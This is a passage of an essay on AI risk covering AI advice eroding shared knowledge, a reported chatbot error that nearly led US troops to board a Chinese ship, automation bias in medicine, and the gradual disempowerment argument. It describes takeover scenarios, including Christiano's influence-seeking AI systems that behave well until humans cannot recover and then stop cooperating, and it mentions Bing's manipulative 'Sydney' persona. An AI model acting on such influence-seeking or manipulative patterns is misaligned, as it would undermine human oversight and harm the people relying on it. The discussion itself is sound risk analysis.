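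In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined which questions disappeared, analysing more than two million from 2020 to 2025. They used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python, a popular programming language. The share rated basic fell from 33% before ChatGPT to under 7% three years later, while the share rated advanced rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of easier questions was concentrated in topics already discussed a great deal on the site, which are the topics AI models should handle best.

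This pattern fits the model, in which people stop making an effort where AI advice is most accurate. It also suggests that the site has lost less knowledge than the totals imply, because repeated questions about basics such as how to write a loop add almost nothing to what programmers collectively know.

But advanced questions have increased only as a share of a much smaller total. If about 15% of all questions in November 2022 were advanced, as in the Python sample, programmers asked roughly 16,000 advanced questions that month. In September 2026 they asked 969 questions of every kind. Even if all 969 were advanced, the monthly number of advanced questions had fallen by about 94%.

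Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a post by Stack Overflow's head of community, who argues that people who call the site dead are confusing a change in how programmers access knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions, but programmers also reported using it to check AI answers. The company has launched a version where AI agents share solutions with each other, which could replace some of what people no longer contribute.

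The roughly 36 million old answers are still available, and AI companies have trained their systems on them. But those answers describe old tools. The model is about whether people replace knowledge as it goes out of date, so the flow of new questions matters more than the size of the archive.

A stronger reply is that programmers may have moved their discussions elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi note that a decline on one site looks the same whether people have stopped sharing what they learn or now share it in company wikis, private chats and the data used to train AI. If programmers tell an assistant whether its solution worked, and the developer trains the next model on those conversations, other programmers can still benefit. But the knowledge would then reach them through a single AI system, with the risks that Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues describe. Programmers also could no longer see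 who had disagreed with an answer or why.

The evidence from Stack Overflow therefore supports one step in the model, that accurate AI advice leads to fewer public contributions. It doesn't show that programmers understand their tools less well or write worse software as a result, which is the harm the model predicts.

### Harm from capability without misalignment

The AI in this model has no aims of its own, never deceives anyone, and gives each user advice that makes her better off at the time. It isn't misaligned, and the harm comes from its capability. In the worked example, an AI with an accuracy of 1 leaves later generations better off than no AI would, while one with an accuracy of 3 leaves them worse off. The usual kind of alignment research would not help, because the AI already does what its users want.

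The harm in the model comes from a decline in the shared knowledge that good judgement depends on. It does not come from poor judgement, since each person correctly works out how much effort is worth her while, and teaching people to weigh AI advice more carefully would change nothing. The model therefore supports the judgement account's claim that good advice can leave people less able to decide well, but it also supports the view that capability is the deeper cause.

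The decline would be hard to notice, because people's decisions improve at first. In the example, the second, third and fourth generations each do worse than the one before, but still better than people did without AI. Whether people could reverse the decline depends on the elasticity of effort. If it is below 4, general knowledge recovers once people stop using the AI, although the first generation to stop would succeed only 34% of the time. If it is above 4 and knowledge has already fallen below the threshold for a community without AI, knowledge does not recover even if people stop using the AI.

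## The false AI report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship

The AI in Acemoglu and colleagues' model gives accurate advice, and the harm takes generations to appear. In spring 2026, one wrong answer from a chatbot nearly led armed US troops to board a Chinese ship.

### How a chatbot's answer became a military operation

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, describes the episode, which happened during the US war with Iran. An analyst at Special Operations Command who was examining intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.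 According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts that commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed troops were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials checked the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

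Almost everything publicly known about the incident comes from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) attributes the detail about armed troops to only two of them. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command, where the intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN's questions. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, didn't immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Nobody has published the report, the ship's name or the date. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, so the claim that the report was "entirely false" rests on the sources' word alone.

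CNN also couldn't establish which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial product or a government system. Accounts of CNN's story differ on how the chatbot got the classified material. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst entered it, while Ynetnews says the system drew on government databases. In the first account the chatbot misread the material it was given, but in the second it may also have retrieved the wrong records. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is unclear whether the analyst knew about the error before the report circulated.

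One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but Perfil points out that no public evidence shows whether the boarding would have led to a clash. American intelligence made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but the two countries did not go to war over it.

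Three Democratic senators have called for inspectors general to investigate the 2026 episode. Their letter also mentions reports that an AI targeting system relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, in Iran. That would be a different kind of error, since a system can process old data correctly and still identify the wrong target. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

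### Why commanders believed the report

Anyone reading an answer in a chat window knows it came from a chatbot, but a commander who receives a standard intelligence report has good reason to think a trained analyst weighed the evidence. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) describes this as a kind of laundering, in which a doubtful claim gains authority by passing through official channels.

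Commanders used to have some reason to trust a report's format, because an analyst needed time and training to produce it. AI can now put any claim into the same format within seconds. Readers can therefore infer much less from the format about how much work went into the claim, but people who have relied on it throughout their careers may take years to adjust.

No public account describes what each reader of the report was thinking. The likeliest explanation for how far it got is that each assumed somebody earlier had checked it. Suppose three people handle a report, and each would catch a particular error 70% of the time if they looked for it. If all three look, the error gets past them 2.7% of the time. If each trusts the other two and looks at only one report in five, the error gets through about 64% of the time. Adding a fourth reader with the same habits brings this down only to 55%.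 (These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.)

Chip.pl observes that there was a "human in the loop" throughout. A person asked the chatbot, a person circulated the report, and other people prepared the operation. The last check worked, but it is not reassuring that the false report got through the earlier stages.

The military had also made such a failure more likely. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to quickly give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI tools. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million of them used one platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions and have no common rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it. Veteran intelligence officials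 said AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly.

The Pentagon office that oversees the use of AI was meanwhile short of staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office had filled three of its 10 posts as of February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, and that a council meant to coordinate them did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. A fully staffed office might have helped write the rules that officials say are missing, though it would probably never have seen the report about the ship.

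### Automation bias, deskilling and missing checks

Automation bias explains only part of the episode, because it can affect only people who know or suspect that they are dealing with a machine. The analyst knew, but the commanders apparently did not, since officials discovered the use of AI only when they examined the report more closely. The commanders instead placed too much trust in a colleague and in a procedure.

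The public accounts show no sign of deskilling, in which people lose the ability to interpret intelligence without AI. The officials who finally looked at the evidence found the mistake in time, so somebody still had the skill. But some officials told CNN that younger analysts who are used to AI tools may trust them too readily. If so, those analysts may also get less practice at checking, which could lead to deskilling later.

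The simplest explanation is poor verification. TechRadar notes that there is no information on what checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, but any that took place didn't catch the error. Checks that weak could also let through a false claim from a careless analyst or a lying informant.

These failures need different remedies. Requiring a second person to check the original evidence would address poor verification. It would do little good if that person asked the same chatbot, and none if they no longer knew how to read a manifest.

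The late check also depended on the type of mistake. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of *commission*, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of *omission*, in which they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. Acting on the false report was an error of commission, and preparing to board a foreign vessel gave officials a strong reason to check the report again. If the chatbot had missed a real shipment of nuclear components, nobody would have launched an operation or had a reason to check.

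### What happens when doctors get wrong advice

The best evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can plant a wrong suggestion and know the right answer. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* recounts a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The radiologists' accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right and fell to between 20% and 46%, depending on experience, when the suggestions were wrong.

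Those figures exaggerate the harm because they compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. In a later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel.

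| Reader's experience | Mammograms: correct despite wrong advice | Brain scans: rated clear without AI | Brain scans: rated clear despite a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers and had no measurable effect on the most experienced ones. But each percentage for the brain scans is based on only 30 ratings, and in the mammography experiment even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after bad advice. Experience seems to reduce the influence of bad advice without eliminating it.

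Warnings and training are not reliable protection either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even when told the system was unreliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors trained to use AI. People also defer more to AI when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is worrying for intelligence work, where checking a claim may mean going back to intercepted messages in another language.

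All these experiments show what happens when the AI is wrong, not whether doctors do better or worse with AI overall. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that found both effects. Wrong advice reduced accuracy below the level people reached without AI, but correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely. (The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since most professionals are right more than a tenth of the time unaided.)

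In mammography, the overall effect of AI support looks good. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The number of cancers appearing between screenings did not increase. Radiologists may still follow the AI when it is wrong, but patients benefit overall if it is right often enough.

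Doctors can also trust AI too little. In a randomised trial of more open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors would have done better by deferring to it, at least on written cases, which leave out much of what happens with a real patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 helped doctors modestly with patient care. So the ship incident doesn't show that people should generally trust AI less. The analyst needed a way to tell whether this particular answer was right.

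### Skill and effort once the AI is gone

The best-known evidence of deskilling is the study of clinicians that Bengio and colleagues mention. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI, some before its introduction and some after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

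This would be a large loss if AI caused it. But the margin of error runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 points, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed over the same months, such as the workload or the mix of patients, could have contributed. Sánchez calls the result a signal that needs further research, not a demonstrated effect.

The loss also has to be weighed against what AI adds while it is in use. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor who got worse without AI but much better with it would still find more adenomas, as long as the AI was available and working.

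Beginners may even learn from AI assistance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six endoscopists and did not assign them to their training at random, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference. The finding is still plausible, because a beginner can use the AI's markings to learn what an adenoma looks like, while an experienced doctor already knows and may just look less carefully.

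Experiments in schools suggest that AI's effect on learning depends on how it helps. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some could use a version designed to give hints rather than answers, and some had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower in an exam without AI than students who had practised with only books and notes. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127% and made no significant difference to exam scores.

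The students with the ordinary chatbot failed to acquire a skill because the chatbot did the work that would have taught them, whereas the endoscopists may have lost one. Either problem would leave people unable to check an AI's answer, but relearning a skill is presumably easier than learning it for the first time.

Using AI may also make people less willing to make an effort afterwards. *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with more than 3,500 people. Participants who used AI did better work on a first task, but the improvement did not carry over to a second task they did alone, and they reported less motivation and more boredom during it. Some disappointment is unsurprising because they had just lost a helpful tool, and motivation reported straight afterwards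 is weak evidence of whether people would persist with a hard problem a month later.

### Would a more capable AI have prevented it?

The danger owed little to the chatbot's capability. It answered a question and wrote a report. It had no control over troops or aircraft, and nobody has suggested that it was pursuing an aim of its own. It had to be fluent enough to write a plausible report, which ELIZA could not have done, but chatbots reached that level years ago. The military had the power to start a confrontation, and it came close to doing so because people trusted the chatbot's false report.

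Ynetnews relays CNN's view that the episode illustrates a more immediate danger than AI going out of control. It is more immediate in that it involved existing tools in ordinary use, although the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere also involved existing models. One near miss can't show which danger is greater. Either a correct answer from the chatbot or an earlier check by a person would have prevented the episode, so this doesn't favour either account. The episode also doesn't confirm the judgement account's distinctive prediction that using AI lastingly changes people's judgement, because there is no evidence that this happened here.

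A more capable AI would probably make fewer mistakes like this one. The Maritime Executive says that recent frontier models are less likely to make things up, though they still can. But people check less when a tool is usually right. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 50 out of 1,000 reports, and wary analysts catch 45 of them, missing five. A better AI makes only 10 errors, but analysts trust it more and catch just four, missing six. If they had stayed as careful as before, they would have missed only one.

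The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because a better AI would have avoided the obvious ones. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster." If AI lets analysts write three times as many reports, the six errors become 18.

Improving the AI can still help. In the example, the better AI does less harm as long as analysts catch more than half of its errors. An organisation can also decide how much to check based on the consequences of a mistake, rather than on how reliable the tool has seemed lately. The US military can't have someone verify tens of millions of prompts, but it launches aircraft in response to very few of the resulting reports. Before those operations, it could require someone to read the original evidence without the chatbot's answer in front of them.

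## The argument that people lose influence gradually

The operation against the Chinese ship needed analysts, pilots and armed troops, and it stopped because some of the people involved looked at the evidence again. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas depend on people to repeat them. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, people could lose their influence without any AI turning against them.

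A gradual loss of human influence needs no sudden jump in AI capability, unlike the abrupt takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The researchers think this disempowerment could end in human extinction.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that governments, markets and cultures mostly give people what they want, though not always fairly. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The rest happens without anyone intending it. For example, a government that wants a productive economy has to keep its workers healthy and educated, even if it holds no elections. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than votes do, and that people overlook it because they have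 never seen a society without it.

AI would weaken the influence people have as workers and as customers. A strike does little harm to an employer who can replace the strikers with software, and a boycott does little if ordinary customers account for only a small part of a company's sales. Where institutions already reward something harmful, such as addictive products, AI systems may also pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

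### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output has gone to workers for over a century. People therefore shape most of what the economy produces through their spending, and most of them get that money by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the new work as well.

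Employers would have strong reasons to switch from human workers to AI. They can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, and employing people brings taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to software. Once young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it. Rising wages would not be reassuring, because in a simplified economic model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do every task.

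They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs. Suppose people start with all the economy's income and their income grows by 2% a year, while the whole economy grows by 10% because AI systems earn and spend the rest. After 30 years, people are 1.8 times as rich but have only about 10% of the income. They can buy plenty of anything AI makes cheaply, such as entertainment. But if the price of land rises in step with the whole economy, they can afford only about a tenth as much land as before. Relative disempowerment can thus turn into absolute disempowerment for anything in fixed supply. (The growth rates are invented, and critics doubt that AI systems would ever have income of their own.)

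### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices, values and every kind of art. They compare its development with evolution, since ideas compete and the ones people repeat survive. An idea can spread without being good for people. A rumour, for example, may spread because it frightens them.

Until now, however, every idea has needed living people to pass it on, which has limited the harm it could do. Communities that adopt ruinous ideas tend to fail, and the ideas disappear with them. Even a harmless idea can die out if it leaves too few people to pass it on. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand followers in nineteenth-century America and have almost none today. This safeguard is weak, since many harmful ideas have lasted for centuries, and AI could remove it.

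Suppose a belief is so harmful that it loses 40% of its followers each generation, and every 100 who remain convert 20 others. Each generation of followers is then 72% as large as the one before (0.6 × 1.2), and the belief dies out. Now suppose that AI systems also convert 1,000 people each generation, however few followers are left. The number of followers settles at about 3,600, although the belief does as much harm as ever. The AI systems only have to keep repeating the belief, perhaps because it gets attention, and they can do this without believing it or wanting anything.

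AI companions could spread in a similar way. People have limited time and patience for each other, while an AI companion can offer as much of both as its user wants. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI friends, therapists and romantic partners to become common for this reason, even where they are worse than human ones.

A company might test two versions of an AI companion on lonely users. The first encourages them to ring a sister they have quarrelled with, and the second just keeps them company. If the encouragement works, those users will spend less time with the app. A company that keeps whichever version people use more will therefore choose the second, and its rivals will copy it. This can happen without anyone deciding that lonely people should stay away from their families. The outcome could be different if users paid more for the companion that helped them, so it depends largely on what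 companies measure and charge for.

Individuals may find it hard to opt out. If most entertainment and conversation pass through AI, someone who refuses to use it will lose touch with other people. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam and online propaganda, but AI can produce and test new kinds of manipulation much faster than people learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues give one example of a cultural pattern that spread through AI. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1, would then adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. This spread is a small case of the loop in the lock-in hypothesis, in which models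 learn from people who have learned from models. But Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually modify their products to keep it from reappearing, so people can still suppress such a pattern when they notice it.

They might not notice a change in their own values. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that cultural disempowerment conceals itself because culture shapes what people want. Losing a job, by contrast, is hard to miss. Sahoo therefore wants governments to act in advance, guided by an index of human influence over culture. The index would be a weighted average of four figures:

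- the share of popular works that people mainly created themselves
- how far people, rather than AI systems, choose what reaches an audience
- how much people interact with each other rather than with AI
- how diverse AI-made and AI-selected culture is, compared with human culture

This index would mostly measure whether people take part in culture, not whether culture is good for them. It would rise if a person promoted a dangerous diet to millions, and it could fall if an AI taught children the piano.

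A more basic difficulty is that values have always changed. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. A change in values is therefore not by itself evidence of harm. How the change came about matters more, in particular whether people heard the arguments against it and could have reversed it.

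### The state

Governments have depended on people for money, force and administration. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could take over much of the work of taxpayers, soldiers and officials. It could also help governments predict and prevent protests.

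Elections might continue, but they would decide less. Politicians may ask an AI which laws to pass, have it draft them, and then rely on it to explain what the laws mean. Governments that held back would worry about falling behind rivals that automated their armies and ministries.

The nearest historical comparison is with states that rely on oil revenue. They depend less on taxes, so citizens have less reason to take part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. But Norway still needs workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and there is no precedent for a government that can do without all of them.

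### How losses spread

Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of their profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Even remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, people can afford food again, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or taxes. A government that protects culture by deciding which AI-made content is acceptable gains power over what voters see.

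Kulveit and colleagues don't put figures on this, but a simple calculation shows how much depends on whether losses in one area cause losses in the others. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence over each of the economy, culture and the state. Each year, they lose one point in each area to AI and win back 10% of whatever they have lost so far. If the three areas don't affect each other, the loss in each settles at 10 points. If each area also loses an extra 3% of the losses in each of the other two every year, the loss settles at 25 points. At 6%, the loss keeps growing until people have no influence left after about 56 years.

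Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include only the forces that speed the process up. They leave out people who organise and resist, which in the calculation means leaving out the 10%. Jedlička expects serious conflict, possibly before advanced AI arrives, because people react to what they think is coming. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly. But Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance might weaken because strikes and protests work less well against institutions that don't need the protesters. Conflict could also end badly, for example if a frightened government put the AI systems under its sole control.

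### Christiano's earlier version

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first half of the essay, humanity goes out "with a whimper" because machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they can't. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't learn that way how to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Police might also reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People notice such failures for a while and choose better measures, but eventually the systems become too complicated for human reasoning to correct.

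The second half describes a sudden catastrophe. Training happens to produce some systems that seek influence, and they behave well while good behaviour brings them more of it. Then a war or a serious cyberattack makes many automated systems fail at once. Once people can no longer recover from such a failure, the influence-seeking systems have no reason to cooperate. Christiano thinks the slow decline could lead to this catastrophe.

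He presents both as what happens if alignment research fails. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose influence even if it succeeds. An AI that does exactly what a company wants can still help the company operate without workers.

### Kasirzadeh's compounding harms

Kasirzadeh describes accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood. Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices connected to the internet give attackers millions of ways in. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information start rioting, and governments,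 too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now much more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. The pandemic shows that shocks spread quickly, but the world recovered, so it is a poor example of an unrecoverable collapse.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. For years before a crash, a bank that runs short of cash can borrow from another, so its trouble doesn't prompt stricter rules. The whole system becomes fragile without any accident serious enough to serve as a warning. Regulators now use stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh suggests developing similar methods for AI.

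Gradual disempowerment, like accumulative risk, builds up slowly, but it doesn't have to end in a collapse. Basic services could keep running and the economy could keep growing while people had less and less say in what the economy was for. Stress tests designed to find fragility might therefore miss it.

### Why the argument fits neither account

Growing capability drives the process, because employers replace workers only with machines that can do their jobs. But no machine escapes human control, which is the typical disaster in the capability account. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) nevertheless treats gradual disempowerment as similar to loss of control. Gradual disempowerment also has much in common with what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control.

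Damaged judgement is one of several ways people could gradually lose influence. It matters most in culture, and in politics when ministers can no longer assess the advice they receive. Sharma and colleagues add that teams of situationally disempowered people and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone, which would shift important work away from human values.

People could also lose influence with their judgement intact. A dock worker may understand exactly what is happening and still have no bargaining power once the port automates its cranes. Neither better judgement nor cranes that follow instructions more reliably would restore that power.

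### Would owners and rulers lose power too?

The most detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, the people who own the machines receive all the income. The gap between 2% and 10% growth in the earlier example would then not arise for humanity as a whole, though nearly all the income might go to a few people. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages.

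The critic applies the same reasoning to culture and the state. People with money would still decide which cultural products succeed, and would tend to copy those who were visibly flourishing. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to stop a process that threatened to remove them from power. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

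This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose power, but it doesn't apply to people who have neither a job nor shares. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning assets doesn't guarantee lasting power, though the aristocrats lost power to other people rather than to AI.

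A better reply is that owning something is different from controlling it. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes company boards that overrule their AI systems and see the share price plummet. Such a board is unlikely to try again. But its shareholders still collect the profits and could spend them on what they like, so they have lost much less than the workers.

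The critic also constructs a version in which everyone does lose power. About 20 AI companies compete in several rival blocs, and people get ahead by letting AI systems pursue projects of their own. Those people come to believe this is right, and they prefer AI that doesn't contradict them. More cautious people use less AI and own a shrinking share of the economy. The critic found this version more convincing than expected, but it requires AI to remain somewhat misaligned for years without seeking power. The critic doubts that this is stable, because people would be using AI to improve alignment throughout.

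### Could AI advisers prevent it?

An honest AI adviser could warn a president or a shareholder that they were losing control. An AI representative for each person could also negotiate on that person's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such representatives, but one of them argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that these would not be enough, because companies and governments would have more powerful ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but she may outwit them because they are human. In future, her cheap model would face one with far more computing power. A company's AI systems can also follow a single plan, whereas millions of personal representatives would have to reconcile what their owners want.

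The essay concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that proposed solutions tend to shift the hard part of the problem somewhere else. The paper he co-authored argues that AI will weaken a government's incentive to serve its citizens, which is a reason to make the same complaint about relying on the state.

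Advisers might still do a lot of good. Their warnings are most useful to people who can act on them together, and if only a few companies and governments lead in AI, they may be able to agree on limits. A warning is less useful to a company that would go bankrupt if it slowed down alone.

### Could people stop the slide in time?

A gradual loss of influence leaves time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem much better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence, so dependence on AI isn't enough.

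The opposite worry is that people will act too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. As safeguards, *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that voters could ban AI from critical sectors or let AI-run companies grow only if they have proved trustworthy. Voters can adopt such rules only while their votes still count, which is a reason to adopt them early.

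Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit reduces profits, the more reason companies have to evade it, and countries that adopt strict limits may fall behind those that don't. They believe intervention is still possible but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) goes further and treats disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers solve alignment. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely disempowerment is.

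*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026), a forum essay, disputes the assumption that institutions already serve people fairly well. It cites a study of 1,779 US policy issues from 1981 to 2002, which found that the majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. It also reports that the share of US adults with the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. If judgement is already poor and institutions are already weak, people could lose influence faster, and improving both would be a way to slow that loss.

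The policy study also gives Kulveit and colleagues some unexpected support. If ordinary voters had so little influence and the country still served many of their interests, something other than votes must have protected them, plausibly the economy's need for their work.

### What to watch for

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular content people create, and how complex laws become. None of these figures would settle the matter alone. Laws were growing longer well before AI, for instance. The following observations would be more telling:

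| What to observe | Evidence for the argument | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of US output | Falls far below 60% as AI improves | Stays near 60% even after AI can do most jobs |
| Governments that live on taxes from AI companies | Cut schooling and civil rights | Maintain them for decades |
| AI companions | Those that isolate people drive out those that help them | Users abandon the harmful ones |
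| Boards and ministers who overrule AI systems | Lose so much that they stop trying | Do so regularly and make the change last |

A fall in workers' share of income would show that people were losing bargaining power, but not whether power was passing to AI systems or to the people who own them. What happens to boards and ministers who overrule AI is better evidence of that. If they can still change course when they want to, people still hold power, though fewer of them do.

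Few people may ever try to overrule AI systems while things are going well, so institutions would need to test deliberately whether they still can. For example, a ministry could reverse a minor policy against its AI system's advice and see whether its staff could carry out the change.

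## Which danger should be ranked first

Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit neatly into either the capability account or the judgement account. Expert panels and AI companies have also differed in how they classify the dangers that the two accounts describe.

### How official assessments sort the dangers

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from widespread use of highly capable AI. They put loss of control under malfunctions, along with fabricated information and faulty code. They put deliberate manipulation under malicious use, and threats to people's autonomy under systemic risks, along with effects on jobs. The categories group dangers by source and do not rank them by size.

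The categories also split loss of control between two chapters. The chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, while the passive kind belongs partly in the chapter on autonomy. Comparing the two chapters is therefore a poor way to find out which danger is worse, because weakened judgement can cause a loss of control.

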